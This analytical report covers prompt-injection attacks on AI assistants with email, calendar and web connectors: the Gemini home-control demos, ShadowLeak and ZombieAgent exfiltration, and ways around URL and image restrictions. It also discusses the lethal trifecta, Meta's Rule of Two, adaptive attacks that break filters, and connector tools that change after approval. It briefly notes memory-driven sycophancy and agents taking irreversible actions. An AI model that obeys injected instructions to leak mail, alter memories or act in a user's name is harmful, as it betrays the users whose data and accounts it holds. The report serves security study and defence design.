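Many of the attacks then took effect only after the user replied, for example by thanking Gemini. Rehberger had used a similar delay to plant false memories in Gemini. In the researchers' accounts and homes, Gemini deleted a calendar event, opened windows, switched on a boiler and joined a Zoom call that showed the user on video. It also sent out the titles of six meetings and the subject of an email by opening a web address in the phone's browser. App launches of this kind worked only on Android.

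The researchers rated the danger by adapting a cybersecurity standard that carmakers use. They scored each of 14 threats for impact and likelihood. The impact score is the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. The likelihood score averages six factors, including the skill and equipment the attacker needs and how much the user has to do.

| Rating | Threats before defences | Threats after defences |
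|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 0 |
| Very high | 2 | 0 |
| High | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 4 |
| Very low | 0 | 4 |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats were high or worse, but their list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. They did not demonstrate all 14. They rated a self-spreading worm as critical based on the email attack, without building one, and relied on an earlier blog post for disinformation through memory. Their likelihood score measures how easy an attack would be, not how often anyone attempts it.

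The ratings after defences deserve more caution because they assume all five defences the researchers recommend are in place, and because the researchers rescored the threats without running the attacks again. The average likelihood falls to 1.17 on a scale of 0 to 3, just under the 1.2 boundary for "unlikely". One more point on any of the six factors would move all six medium threats back to high.

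Google learned of the attacks on 22 February 2025 and asked for 90 days. In a statement of 26 June, it said it had put several defences in place before the disclosure, including more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that detect prompt injection. It said "extensive internal testing" had validated them but gave no figures in the statement. Google called the attacks "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' video recordings of them.

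A similar attack on ChatGPT followed in September 2025. Tom's Hardware stressed that the attack works only if the user has already connected Gmail and Calendar, and that the outcome depends on how OpenAI handles outside content. More users would have met the first condition as more plans gained the Google connectors.

#### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the user asks OpenAI's deep research agent to study their recent email. The agent reads an attacker's message among the others, finds an employee's name and address, and opens a web page whose URL contains them. Nothing appears on the user's screen. Image attacks send data from the user's device, where a company can monitor traffic, but this request comes from OpenAI's servers, so the company's security tools would not detect it.

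This route is also harder to block than images. ChatGPT can work without images from unknown sites, but deep research is meant to open pages on sites the user doesn't know. Radware found no restriction on web addresses comparable to the check on images.

Radware reports a 100% success rate for the final version of the email but does not say how many tests it ran. Earlier versions failed because the model refused, treated the address as suspicious or left out the personal details. Radware revised the email partly by reading the reasoning that the agent displayed. OpenAI's training therefore made the attack more difficult, but a patient attacker could keep trying on their own account at no risk. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious.

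OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged the problem on 3 September. According to Radware, OpenAI now let ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as given, so the model could not add private data to them. The ZombieAgent attack got around this by giving ChatGPT a set of ready-made addresses, so that the ones it opened revealed the data. Claude's choice of links later leaked information in a similar way. Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September, the day after OpenAI announced general availability, and OpenAI took nearly 12 weeks to fix it.

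OpenAI had also prevented ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that had already used a connector. Radware found that ChatGPT could still do the reverse, reading a planted memory and then opening the mailbox. In one variant the planted material altered the user's stored medical history, which led to harmful advice.

Radware also described how the attack could spread. ChatGPT would collect addresses from the victim's inbox and pass them to the attacker's server, which would email the same malicious message to each address.

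### Whether attackers have used connectors to steal data

Researchers staged all six attacks, and the best evidence suggests that few outsiders exploited the same flaws. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against its customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says that ShadowLeak was not evidence of a campaign against real victims. Nassi and colleagues used only their own accounts. The developers fixed the flaws behind EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent before the public learned of them.

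A real attacker would also face obstacles that Radware's demonstration removed. Radware placed the valuable email in the inbox and asked the question that led the agent to it. An outsider would have to guess what the victim keeps, hope the victim has connected the account, and wait for a request that brings up the malicious message. Ordinary phishing avoids most of these obstacles, which may be why criminals have been slow to change methods.

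Incident databases can make the problem look worse than it is. In the OECD's AI incident monitor, *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) describes AgentFlayer as a case where someone "exploited" ChatGPT "to cause harm", although it was a demonstration. Another entry, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), is worded more carefully and says ShadowLeak "could have directly led to harm". Anyone counting harmful incidents from the monitor would need to read each entry.

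However, a successful theft might leave little to report. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen a broken image, and a victim of ShadowLeak would have seen a normal research report, with no trace in their company's traffic logs. Only OpenAI could check its servers for similar requests, and Radware's timeline doesn't show whether OpenAI did. The lack of known victims is therefore stronger evidence that no data was stolen for EchoLeak, where Microsoft made a statement, than for ShadowLeak.

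By October 2026, Barracuda had found phishing emails that targeted AI assistants as well as people. The emails don't show that any assistant obeyed them or that data left an account. Theft through connectors may well be rare, but the evidence is too weak to say how rare.

### Read access and write access

Like read-only MCP tools, an assistant that can only read can still leak private data. EchoLeak, AgentFlayer and ShadowLeak all took data without any write action in the connected account. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot could not send email on its own. ZombieAgent could spread through a victim's contacts because the attacker's server would send the messages. Requiring users to confirm every write would not have stopped any of these attacks.

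Controlling how data can leave the assistant, and which outside text can share a context with private data, helps prevent theft. The fixes for ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent restricted how data could leave. Radware had a way around the ShadowLeak fix in less than two months. OpenAI's 2026 crawler-based rule for web addresses is stricter than the one Radware defeated.

Write access adds harms that asking the user for confirmation can prevent. Someone who asked about the day's meetings will probably refuse if Gemini asks to open a window. Google responded to Nassi and colleagues partly by adding more confirmations. These work best when a request is rare and obviously out of place. Requests to approve routine email replies are more likely to cause consent fatigue. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists "Always allow" among the choices on an approval card, so one approval given out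 of fatigue can cover many later actions.

Sending a message is both a write action and a way to send data out. Once ChatGPT could send mail through Gmail, that one connection provided the whole lethal trifecta, and an attacker no longer needed to trick the product into loading an image. Whether the theft succeeds then depends heavily on the approval settings. OpenAI states in the whitepaper that ChatGPT requires confirmation before external write actions, but also that administrators can choose looser settings. The help page offers "Allow all actions" for some apps, so confirmation is usual but not guaranteed.

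Enterprise administrators can restrict an action's inputs, for example so that ChatGPT sends email only to approved domains or searches only messages from approved senders. The restriction applies whatever the model has read, which makes it one of the few deterministic defences available for connectors. It could block data theft by email and keep many strangers' messages out of the model's context. OpenAI describes it as a control for enterprise administrators, so an individual who connects a personal Gmail account has to rely on the weaker protection of approval cards and OpenAI's own filters.

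Connectors made the conditions for an existing kind of attack common. A ChatGPT user with the Zapier plugin could already lose email this way in 2023, but now the developer supplies the connection, the assistant decides when to use it, and the mailbox may also feed the assistant's memory. Read access accounts for most of the increase in privacy risk. Write access adds a smaller set of harms that are easier to notice and, in Nassi and colleagues' calendar and home examples, mostly easy to reverse. Messages sent in the user's name are harder to take back. Anyone with a user's phone number can write to their Apple Messages inbox, and on 20 August 2026 OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Business* release notes a plugin that can search those conversations, including ordinary text messages, and send replies.

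## Criteria for when a feature changes the risk, from June 2025

Researchers exposed the attacks on connectors one at a time, after each feature had shipped. To decide before launch whether a new feature needs a risk report, a developer needs a test based on a list of what the product can do. Two such tests appeared in 2025, Willison's lethal trifecta on 16 June and Meta's Agents Rule of Two on 31 October.

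### The lethal trifecta

Willison argued that an attacker can easily steal data from any system that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, because language models follow instructions in any content they process. He listed 14 earlier cases, dating back to April 2023, in products including Slack, Amazon Q and xAI's Grok.

The theft requires private data to steal, untrusted content that carries the attacker's instructions to the model, and a way to send the data out. Willison concluded that only removing one of these three parts reliably prevents it. He told people who combine tools from different makers to avoid having all three together, because no vendor can fix the problem for them.

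Some parts of the lethal trifecta are easier to remove than others. In notes collected as Willison (2026), *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he says the ability to send data out is the easiest to restrict without making a system far less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2026, does this by limiting outgoing requests. Removing private data suits some tasks. OpenAI's Atlas browser, for example, has a logged-out mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials. Untrusted content is hard to keep out. After Zenity Labs showed that a malicious support ticket could make Cursor leak login keys, Cursor advised users to connect only to MCP servers that handle trusted content. Willison thought this difficult because attackers have so many ways to get text in.

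A developer may also wrongly believe a part is gone. Salesforce's AgentForce assistant loaded images only from approved sites, but the list still included a domain whose registration had expired. In September 2025 Willison described how security researchers registered that domain and received customers' details through it.

### The Rule of Two

In Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session, until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably:

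- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as a file, a booking or an account setting. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check provided by the developer.

Meta credits both Willison and a rule that Google's Chromium browser project has used since 2019. Chromium's rule allows code to have at most two of three properties: handling untrustworthy input, being written in an unsafe programming language, and running with high privilege. Chrome's security team generally refuses to approve a feature that has all three.

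| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Theft of private data | Theft and harmful actions |
| What the attacker wants | Private data | Private data or control of a sensitive system |
| What the agent can do | Send data out | Send data out or change something |
| Unit | The whole system | One session |
| If all three are present | Remove one | Remove one, or require approval |

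Willison thought the Rule of Two neatly fixed the trifecta's main limitation, that it covers only data theft. He then found a problem in Meta's diagram, which labelled any combination of two properties "safe", including untrustworthy input and the power to change things (Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*, blog series). An agent with those two properties could still do damage without access to private data.

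Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can write only to places that don't matter, such as a sealed test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's clarification makes the rule stricter than it looks, because an agent that can write to an important system already has B and C, and any stranger's text in the session gives it A as well.

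People also use Willison's term "lethal trifecta" loosely. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, reports a Microsoft analysis that applied it to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In that analysis, the third part includes acting on outside services as well as communicating with them, which is closer to Meta's C. Developers who claim to have avoided the trifecta should therefore say which version they mean.

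### Three cases

| Set-up | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with memory, no web access | Private data | B, and C if saving a note counts as changing state |
| Gmail connector with browsing | All three | All three |
| Connector that can only write | At most a way out | C, and B if the service is sensitive |

The chat with memory passes both tests, provided that "no web access" also rules out loading images from outside sites. Rehberger's 2024 attack on ChatGPT for macOS used such images to send out conversations. The tests give different results once the user uploads a document from a stranger. The trifecta is still incomplete, because the assistant has no way to send data out. Under the Rule of Two, the session now has A (untrusted input) and B (private data), and it may also have C (changing state) if the assistant can save a memory. Meta's definition leaves unclear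 whether an assistant's own notes count as state. Counting them makes sense, because a planted note can affect every later conversation.

When an assistant has both Gmail and browsing, the inbox exposes it to private data and strangers' text, and the browser gives it a way to send data out. Both tests flag the combination, but they lead to different remedies. Willison would remove one of the three parts, most likely by restricting the browser. Meta also allows all three with approval, and describes ways to weaken each property, such as reading mail only from trusted senders or opening only web addresses that the agent did not construct. Another option is for the assistant to browse first, then lose web access for the rest of the session before it opens the mailbox. It could then compare hotel prices with an old booking confirmation, but could not look up something it had found in the mail.

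The tests differ most over a write-only connector, such as one that can create payments but cannot read the account. If the assistant also browses the web, a malicious page could lead it to pay the attacker. The trifecta is incomplete because the assistant has no private data to steal. But under the Rule of Two, the assistant has all three properties and needs approval for each payment.

A feature that lets an assistant write can also let an attacker extract data, depending on what happens to the output. In May 2026 Willison described how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Although only the user received these messages, they could contain images from outside sites, so opening one could give an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

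### How a harmless feature completes a dangerous set

A developer who reviews each launch separately can approve every part of the trifecta. A memory feature passes review in a chat without web access, and a web tool passes in a chat that holds no private data. Together they gave Claude all three parts, which let Ayush Paul's site extract his name and employer. Whichever feature launches second completes the trifecta, even though it may be no more dangerous on its own than the first.

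A feature can also meet a criterion that its name doesn't suggest. In September 2025, Notion, a workspace app, released agents with a web search tool that accepted full web addresses as well as search terms. The tool could therefore send information out. Hidden text in a PDF could make the agent put client data into an address and send it to an attacker.

To review the whole set, a developer could list the parts each feature supplies and combine the lists for everything a user can switch on together. Ten optional features allow 1,024 combinations, but the developer can start with the most permissive one, because if it lacks a part, so do all the others. Where users can add their own MCP servers, the developer has to assume that any missing part is available.

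Meta suggested that tools could declare their Rule of Two properties, so that a product could allow a call, block it or ask for approval. That would help when the declarations are accurate, but a malicious server's author could make a false one, just as they can label a destructive MCP tool read-only.

### Why filters are disputed

Both criteria would matter much less if developers could reliably block injected instructions. Many products try to block them with filters, usually separate models that scan text for signs of an attack. Willison distrusts vendors who claim to catch 95% of attacks, because "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". He has said the same about 99%.

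The Economist argued in September 2025 that AI companies should learn from Victorian engineers, who overbuilt to make safe structures from iron they couldn't trust. Willison replied that an attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that get through, which isn't a problem with faulty iron.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, an attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts and about a 63% chance after 100. If a filter misses 5% of attacks, and every missed attack works, the chance after 100 attempts is over 99%.

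Real attempts aren't independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. The formula gives a similar figure after ten attempts, 38%, but 99% after 100. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repetition helps less and less. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how long one well-protected target will hold out. The average harm from a mass mailing can be estimated without it. If an email has a 1% chance of working on each of 10,000 users, it will work on 100 of them on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

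### *The Attacker Moves Second*

The strongest evidence against relying on filters came from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written by 14 researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences. For most of these, the originally reported success rates for attacks were near zero, but those results generally came from static tests, which reuse a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. In their search method, for example, a language model proposes attacks, tests them against the defended system and rewrites the ones that come closest to working.

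The table shows the rates from the paper's main chart. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's rules. The other defences target prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Static or weak attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell sources apart | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% |
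| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | 0% | 99% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 62% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | 0% | 90% |
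| Data Sentinel | Checks whether text disrupts a secret task | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares tool calls | 0% | 89% |

The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

The tests used different benchmarks, so the table can't rank the defences. The attackers also had advantages that a stranger sending an email lacks, such as large computing resources and, for the detectors, the detector's own confidence score. But an attacker can practise on their own account, as Radware did with ShadowLeak. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Three weeks after the paper appeared, Meta similarly recommended its own PromptGuard alongside the Rule of Two, but not as a substitute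 for it.

Some people thought even this consensus was overdue. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the security blogger mbgsec welcomed Meta's statement that prompt injection is unsolved and complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still claimed they could fix it.

### Replies in 2026

Later work supports parts of both positions. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that attacks from one public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then built a stronger attacker from 16 agents that share notes and get up to 320 tries in total. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker had to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one, a user who booked a tutoring session ended up with an unwanted entry of vital signs in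 a health tracker.

Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 tries and in 66% over the full budget. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, each resisted in 1% over the full budget. The researchers had switched off the protections around the Gemini models and chose harmless goals, so these figures don't measure how often theft from a product would succeed. When the researchers used weaker Gemini models as the attacker, Argon resisted in every scenario over the first 150 tries. A developer's published success rate therefore reflects resistance only to the attackers available at the time.

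*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks than research in 2025 had. On a small Qwen model, the strongest static attacks on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time. The adaptive rate is still too high to rely on these defences.

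Narisetty and colleagues examined defences outside the model, which restrict what an agent may do regardless of what it has read. They point out that researchers had mostly tested these with static attacks too, the method that had made the 12 defences look strong. They retested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The researchers say the test establishes little because it used one weak model and one hand-written style of attack, but it does suggest that fixed rules are harder to beat than detectors.

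In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid secrets in a system prompt and attacked nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model broke within 300 rounds, while a fixed filter on the output allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the filter blocked text copied from the system prompt, and the scoring looked for the same kind of exact match, so both could have missed a secret that the model spelled backwards. Such a filter also needs to know in advance what to block, which is possible for a password but not for everything private in an inbox. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells AI testing.

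### What the criteria miss

**Persistence.** Meta's Rule of Two counts properties within a session and treats a new session as a fresh context. Memory breaks that assumption because planted instructions can carry over between sessions, as *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found in both agents it tested. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), a malicious document makes an agent store a financial forecast, which the agent writes into a report for the user three days later. Each session can follow the Rule of Two even if the sessions together break it. A developer can close much of this gap by treating any note saved from a session with untrusted text as untrusted in every later session. The trifecta has less of this problem because it applies to the whole system.

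**Absence of the user.** The Rule of Two allows all three properties if a person approves the agent's actions, but that person may be asleep when the agent acts. Meta acknowledges that approval is disruptive or ineffective for background work and hopes that other models can eventually supervise instead. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes how a poisoned preference, combined with overly broad permissions, can lead an agent to take an irreversible action. Approval is weak even when the user is present. In an evaluation Anthropic published in 2026, only 13.6% of paid testers refused a dangerous command.

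An agent can delete the wrong files without any attacker being involved. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks its rule does not cover. One of its examples is a coding agent that changes production systems with little human involvement. The rule allows this as long as the agent reads only trusted data, but the agent's mistakes could still do serious damage.

Both tests count the routes open to an attacker, so they don't measure sycophancy, which needs no attacker. Jain and colleagues found that memory can make a model much more sycophantic, yet a chat with memory and no web access has at most two of the properties in either test.

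**Harm inside a trusted service.** In Meta's example, a safe email agent may send new messages only to trusted recipients. This limit would not have stopped the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration, because the user's chief executive is a trusted recipient. Nor would it stop an agent from deleting a shared calendar using its owner's login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised.

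### When to write a risk report

Under Willison's criterion, a report would be better triggered by any launch that adds or widens one part of the trifecta in a product where users can have the other two than by a launch that completes it. A launch can complete the trifecta only once per product. ChatGPT users with the right plugins already had all three parts in May 2023, so no later launch could have completed the set for them. ChatGPT's use of past chats, introduced in April 2025, would have qualified under the broader trigger because it greatly expanded the private data available to the assistant. In the report, the developer would state which part it had removed or how data might still get out.

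Under the Rule of Two, more cases need a report, because any new write action to an important service counts. The developer would have to identify sessions that can have all three properties, say who approves the agent's actions, and explain what happens if that person approves everything. A connector that gained the ability to edit a calendar would need a new report even if it gained no new read access.

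Developers who put more faith in model training and filters could run the same adaptive attacks with the feature on and off, and publish a report if the success rate rose. To be useful, the report would have to state the number of attempts and the model used as the attacker. Developers would also have to repeat the test when better attackers became available, even if the feature had not changed.

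All three triggers need additions. A feature that keeps information between sessions, or acts while the user is away, should require a report however few of the properties it has. Memory should also require a comparison of answers with and without stored notes, because a prompt injection test would not detect sycophancy.

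## 2025 to 2026: apps inside the chat and connectors that change after approval

Third-party apps let other companies decide when an assistant gains a new ability, sometimes months after a user has connected the app. A risk report tied to a launch assumes that the assistant's developer makes that decision. Anthropic had a directory of outside connectors for Claude by July 2025, and OpenAI opened ChatGPT to third-party apps that October.

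### How an app gets into ChatGPT

An app is an MCP server with an optional interface that ChatGPT displays in the conversation. In one example from OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025), a user discussing a home purchase browses Zillow's listings on a map inside the chat. The other launch partners were Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma and Spotify. On 6 October 2025 OpenAI offered apps to logged-in users on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Developer mode, released a month earlier, had been open only to paying subscribers.

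Users can call an app by name, and ChatGPT can suggest one that fits the conversation. On first use, ChatGPT asks the user to connect the app and explains what data its developer may receive. After that, the model fills in whatever inputs the app's tools specify, often from the conversation. The Decoder's *Developers can now build and deploy both apps and agents* reports that apps can also pass context to the model. According to VentureBeat, an app can appear inline in the chat, in a small window that stays in view, or full screen.

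OpenAI opened app submissions to all developers on 17 December 2025 and added an app directory to ChatGPT. It now publishes apps as plugins, which may also contain skills (packaged instructions for a task).

To submit a plugin, a developer verifies their identity, proves that they control the server's domain and provides a test account. The developer also provides five test cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. OpenAI connects to the server and copies the definition of each tool, including its name, description, inputs and the labels that mark it as read-only or destructive. If the review team approves the plugin, the developer chooses when to publish it.

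OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit tools from asking for the full conversation history or a precise location, and prohibit plugins from collecting health records, payment card data, government identity numbers or passwords. A plugin may embed pages from its own domain in the chat, including a full editor. It may sell physical goods but not subscriptions, and it may not show advertisements or transfer money.

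Some of the rules address problems that researchers found in 2023. Expedia's old plugin included an instruction for ChatGPT to use it for every travel question. The guidelines now forbid descriptions that steer the model towards one plugin or interfere with others. They also ban hidden instructions and attempts to obtain secrets. These rules are far more specific than anything OpenAI wrote for users when it launched apps.

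### Claude's directory

Anthropic's connector directory is the same in all Claude products. Anthropic scans each submitted server automatically and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label. It may then select connectors that look especially useful for closer review, in which staff test that each tool works. Connectors that pass get a "Verified" label. Users can also add "Custom" connectors, which Anthropic has not reviewed.

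Anthropic's rules for connectors resemble OpenAI's. Anthropic bars connectors from extracting Claude's memories, chat history or uploaded files, and from collecting conversation data they don't need, even for logging. Developers must put reading and writing in separate tools, because Claude can run read-only tools without asking each time but always asks before running a destructive one. Developers must also own or control the services they connect to, but Anthropic doesn't require technical proof of domain ownership to list a connector.

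The label mainly affects how users find a connector and whether it can embed websites in the chat. Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same access as any other connector's. Anthropic previously wrote in the directory's documentation that it reviewed Verified connectors "for security, reliability, and compatibility". It now tells users that verification "isn't a security audit" and that a connector's tools can change after review. The new wording is more useful, though less reassuring, because a functional test shows that a tool works but not what else its operator does with the data.

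### What the companies told users

OpenAI's launch post names the feature, so it meets the first requirement of the four-part test. Its passage on safety and privacy mostly lists duties for developers, who must follow OpenAI's usage policies, publish a privacy policy and collect as little data as possible. The only risk it clearly conveys to users is that another company may receive their data. OpenAI did not mention prompt injection, testing or remaining risk in the post, although less than four weeks earlier it had called developer mode, which uses the same protocol, "powerful but dangerous".

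There was some reason for the different tone, because OpenAI had chosen the first partners itself, while subscribers in developer mode could connect to anyone's server. That reason became weaker in December, when any verified developer could apply. In *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI promised to show users each app's privacy policy and the types of data it may receive, and to cut off an app's access as soon as the user disconnects it. OpenAI again reported no tests, such as one measuring how often its reviewers catch a malicious app.

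Anthropic's current advice does better on two of the requirements, since it describes the risk of prompt injection and states plainly what Anthropic cannot guarantee. But it contains no test results, and it is not established whether Anthropic published any when the directory opened. In July 2025 Anthropic described the directory as a "trusted place" to find good MCP servers, while the directory's submission process was still under development.

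### What PromptArmor counted

PromptArmor, a security company that sells monitoring of AI connectors, tracked the Claude and ChatGPT connector catalogues from mid-May to the end of June 2026. It reported in *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* that 931 of 2,517 connectors, or 37%, changed in some way. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, with write tools rising from 3 to 10 and destructive tools from 0 to 4. Slack's went from 14 tools to 32, and Miro's connector for Claude from 5 to 31.

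PromptArmor doesn't explain its method, but the categories suggest that it compared successive copies of what each connector advertises.

| Change | Count | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 | How many can write, although OpenAI labelled 196 of those on ChatGPT destructive |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 | Whether the developer fixed a typo or changed when the model calls the tool |
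| Tools with changed inputs | 664 | Whether they now ask for more data or less |
| Connectors that began sending instructions to the model | 283 | Whether the developers had just written the instructions |
| New permission scopes | 86 | How many users granted them |
| Connectors with a changed server address | 50 | Whether existing users moved to the new address |
| Read-only connectors that gained write tools | 21 | Whether users had to give consent again |
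| Tools relabelled from read-only to write | 12 | Whether the tool changed or the developer corrected a label |
| Connectors available in a new part of the product | 8 | Whether this gave them any more data |

These categories add up to 3,937 changes, or about one every 15 minutes over six weeks. PromptArmor may have included other kinds of change in its headline figure of one every nine minutes, but it doesn't say so.

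The 37% figure is also hard to interpret. PromptArmor says it tracked connectors that were already live, but the two catalogues held 1,442 at the start of its charts and 2,468 at the end. Its total of 2,517 therefore seems to include connectors that were added partway through, and perhaps some that disappeared. Those had less time to change, so the share that changed was probably higher than 37% among connectors present for the whole period.

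The changes were unevenly spread. Eighteen vendors, led by Datadog with 310, account for 1,898 change events. One release can produce many events, as when Zscaler added 122 tools to its Claude connector on 24 June. Slack, Brex and Dropbox appear to account for 57 of the 86 new permission scopes. Dropbox's scopes rose from zero to eight, but part of that rise may reflect how Dropbox declared them, since its connector could already write to users' files and so must have had some permission.

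Both catalogues also grew. ChatGPT's went from 1,014 to 1,933 connectors and from 7,148 to 20,214 tools, while Claude's went from 428 to 535 connectors and from 5,905 to 7,750 tools. Tools added to existing connectors equal only about 11% of the combined growth in tools, so most of the growth came from connectors that a user or administrator would have had to choose for the first time.

The share of ChatGPT connectors with at least one write tool rose from 38% to 46%, narrowing the gap with Claude, where the share rose from 54% to 55%. ChatGPT's destructive tools tripled to 2,415, growing slightly faster than its read-only tools.

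### What the count does not show about harm

PromptArmor reports no theft, deletion or other damage from any of these changes. A larger catalogue of tools gives an attacker more options after a successful prompt injection. Write access changes the kind of damage possible, but only 21 read-only connectors gained it, less than 1% of those tracked. New tools can be safer than the ones they replace, for example when a developer splits one broad tool into separate tools for reading and deleting, as Anthropic requires.

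When a connector changes after a company approves it, OpenAI may still have reviewed the change. Under OpenAI's rule for published apps, which a developer quotes in the forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, names, inputs and descriptions were "locked for safety" until OpenAI had reviewed a new version. The rule seems to have been in force during PromptArmor's study, so OpenAI may have approved many of the ChatGPT changes that PromptArmor counted. PromptArmor says that such changes rarely come with notice or a request for renewed consent, which is a problem for a company that approved a connector because it was read-only, even if OpenAI reviewed the change.

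Permission scopes limit some of these changes. A connector that needs more access than the user has granted normally has to send them back to the outside service's sign-in page, but one that was given broad access at the start can add write tools without this step. The study doesn't show how many of the 21 connectors already had the access they needed.

PromptArmor suggests using a vendor's past rate of change to estimate its future risk. This may help a company decide which connectors to check most often. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a careful vendor may update its connector every week, while a malicious one needs to change it only once.

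The count also misses changes that don't alter a tool's advertised definition. The operator of a search tool could start keeping every query, or returning results that contain hidden instructions, without editing the tool's description. Comparing tool lists would not detect either change.

### Instructions placed in the model's context

According to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, ChatGPT began in May 2026 to read the instructions an author can supply for a whole MCP server, which it uses alongside the tool descriptions.

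PromptArmor found no connectors using the field at the start of its study and 283 by the end. Some of that increase may have come from ChatGPT beginning to read the field, since MCP already let servers send such instructions and developers could have written them earlier for other assistants. Either way, ChatGPT users with those connectors now had another company's instructions in the model's context, and most would never have seen them.

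Most connectors use the field to help the model use their tools well. PromptArmor's main worrying example is Aleph, whose instructions tell the model to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete, or needed an awkward workaround. This seems meant to improve the product, but the feedback could include private data the user was working on. PromptArmor doesn't show that it did. The case is borderline under OpenAI's rules, which allow a tool to collect only what it needs and tell plugins to act only within the task the user authorised. A user who asks for a sales figure has not obviously authorised the plugin to tell the vendor what went wrong with the answer.

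Instructions could also affect conversations beyond the connector's own tools, as the AMZPRO plugin's hidden description did in 2023 when it changed the language of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI forbids interference with other plugins and checks the instructions before publishing them. The change let hundreds of outside companies place more text in the model's context, but the short changelog entry tells developers about the new field without assessing the risks for users.

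### Connectors that call another AI service

In *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, PromptArmor assessed all 7,517 tools in the 487 connectors then available for Claude. It judged 386 tools, from 189 connectors (39% of the total), highly likely to send requests to another AI service.

That share would be smaller if PromptArmor had counted tools, since about 5% of them were affected, but in 54 connectors at least half the tools were. The flagged tools include 109 that generate content, 85 that search by meaning instead of exact words, and 81 that summarise or answer questions. One of Zoom's five tools is flagged, a search of meeting recordings. PromptArmor says Zoom may pass a query to any of twelve subcontractors and ten families of models.

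The title overstates the evidence. PromptArmor assessed how likely each tool was to use another AI service, but did not report seeing any tool send data to one. A vendor can also run search by meaning on a model it hosts itself, in which case the data may not leave the vendor.

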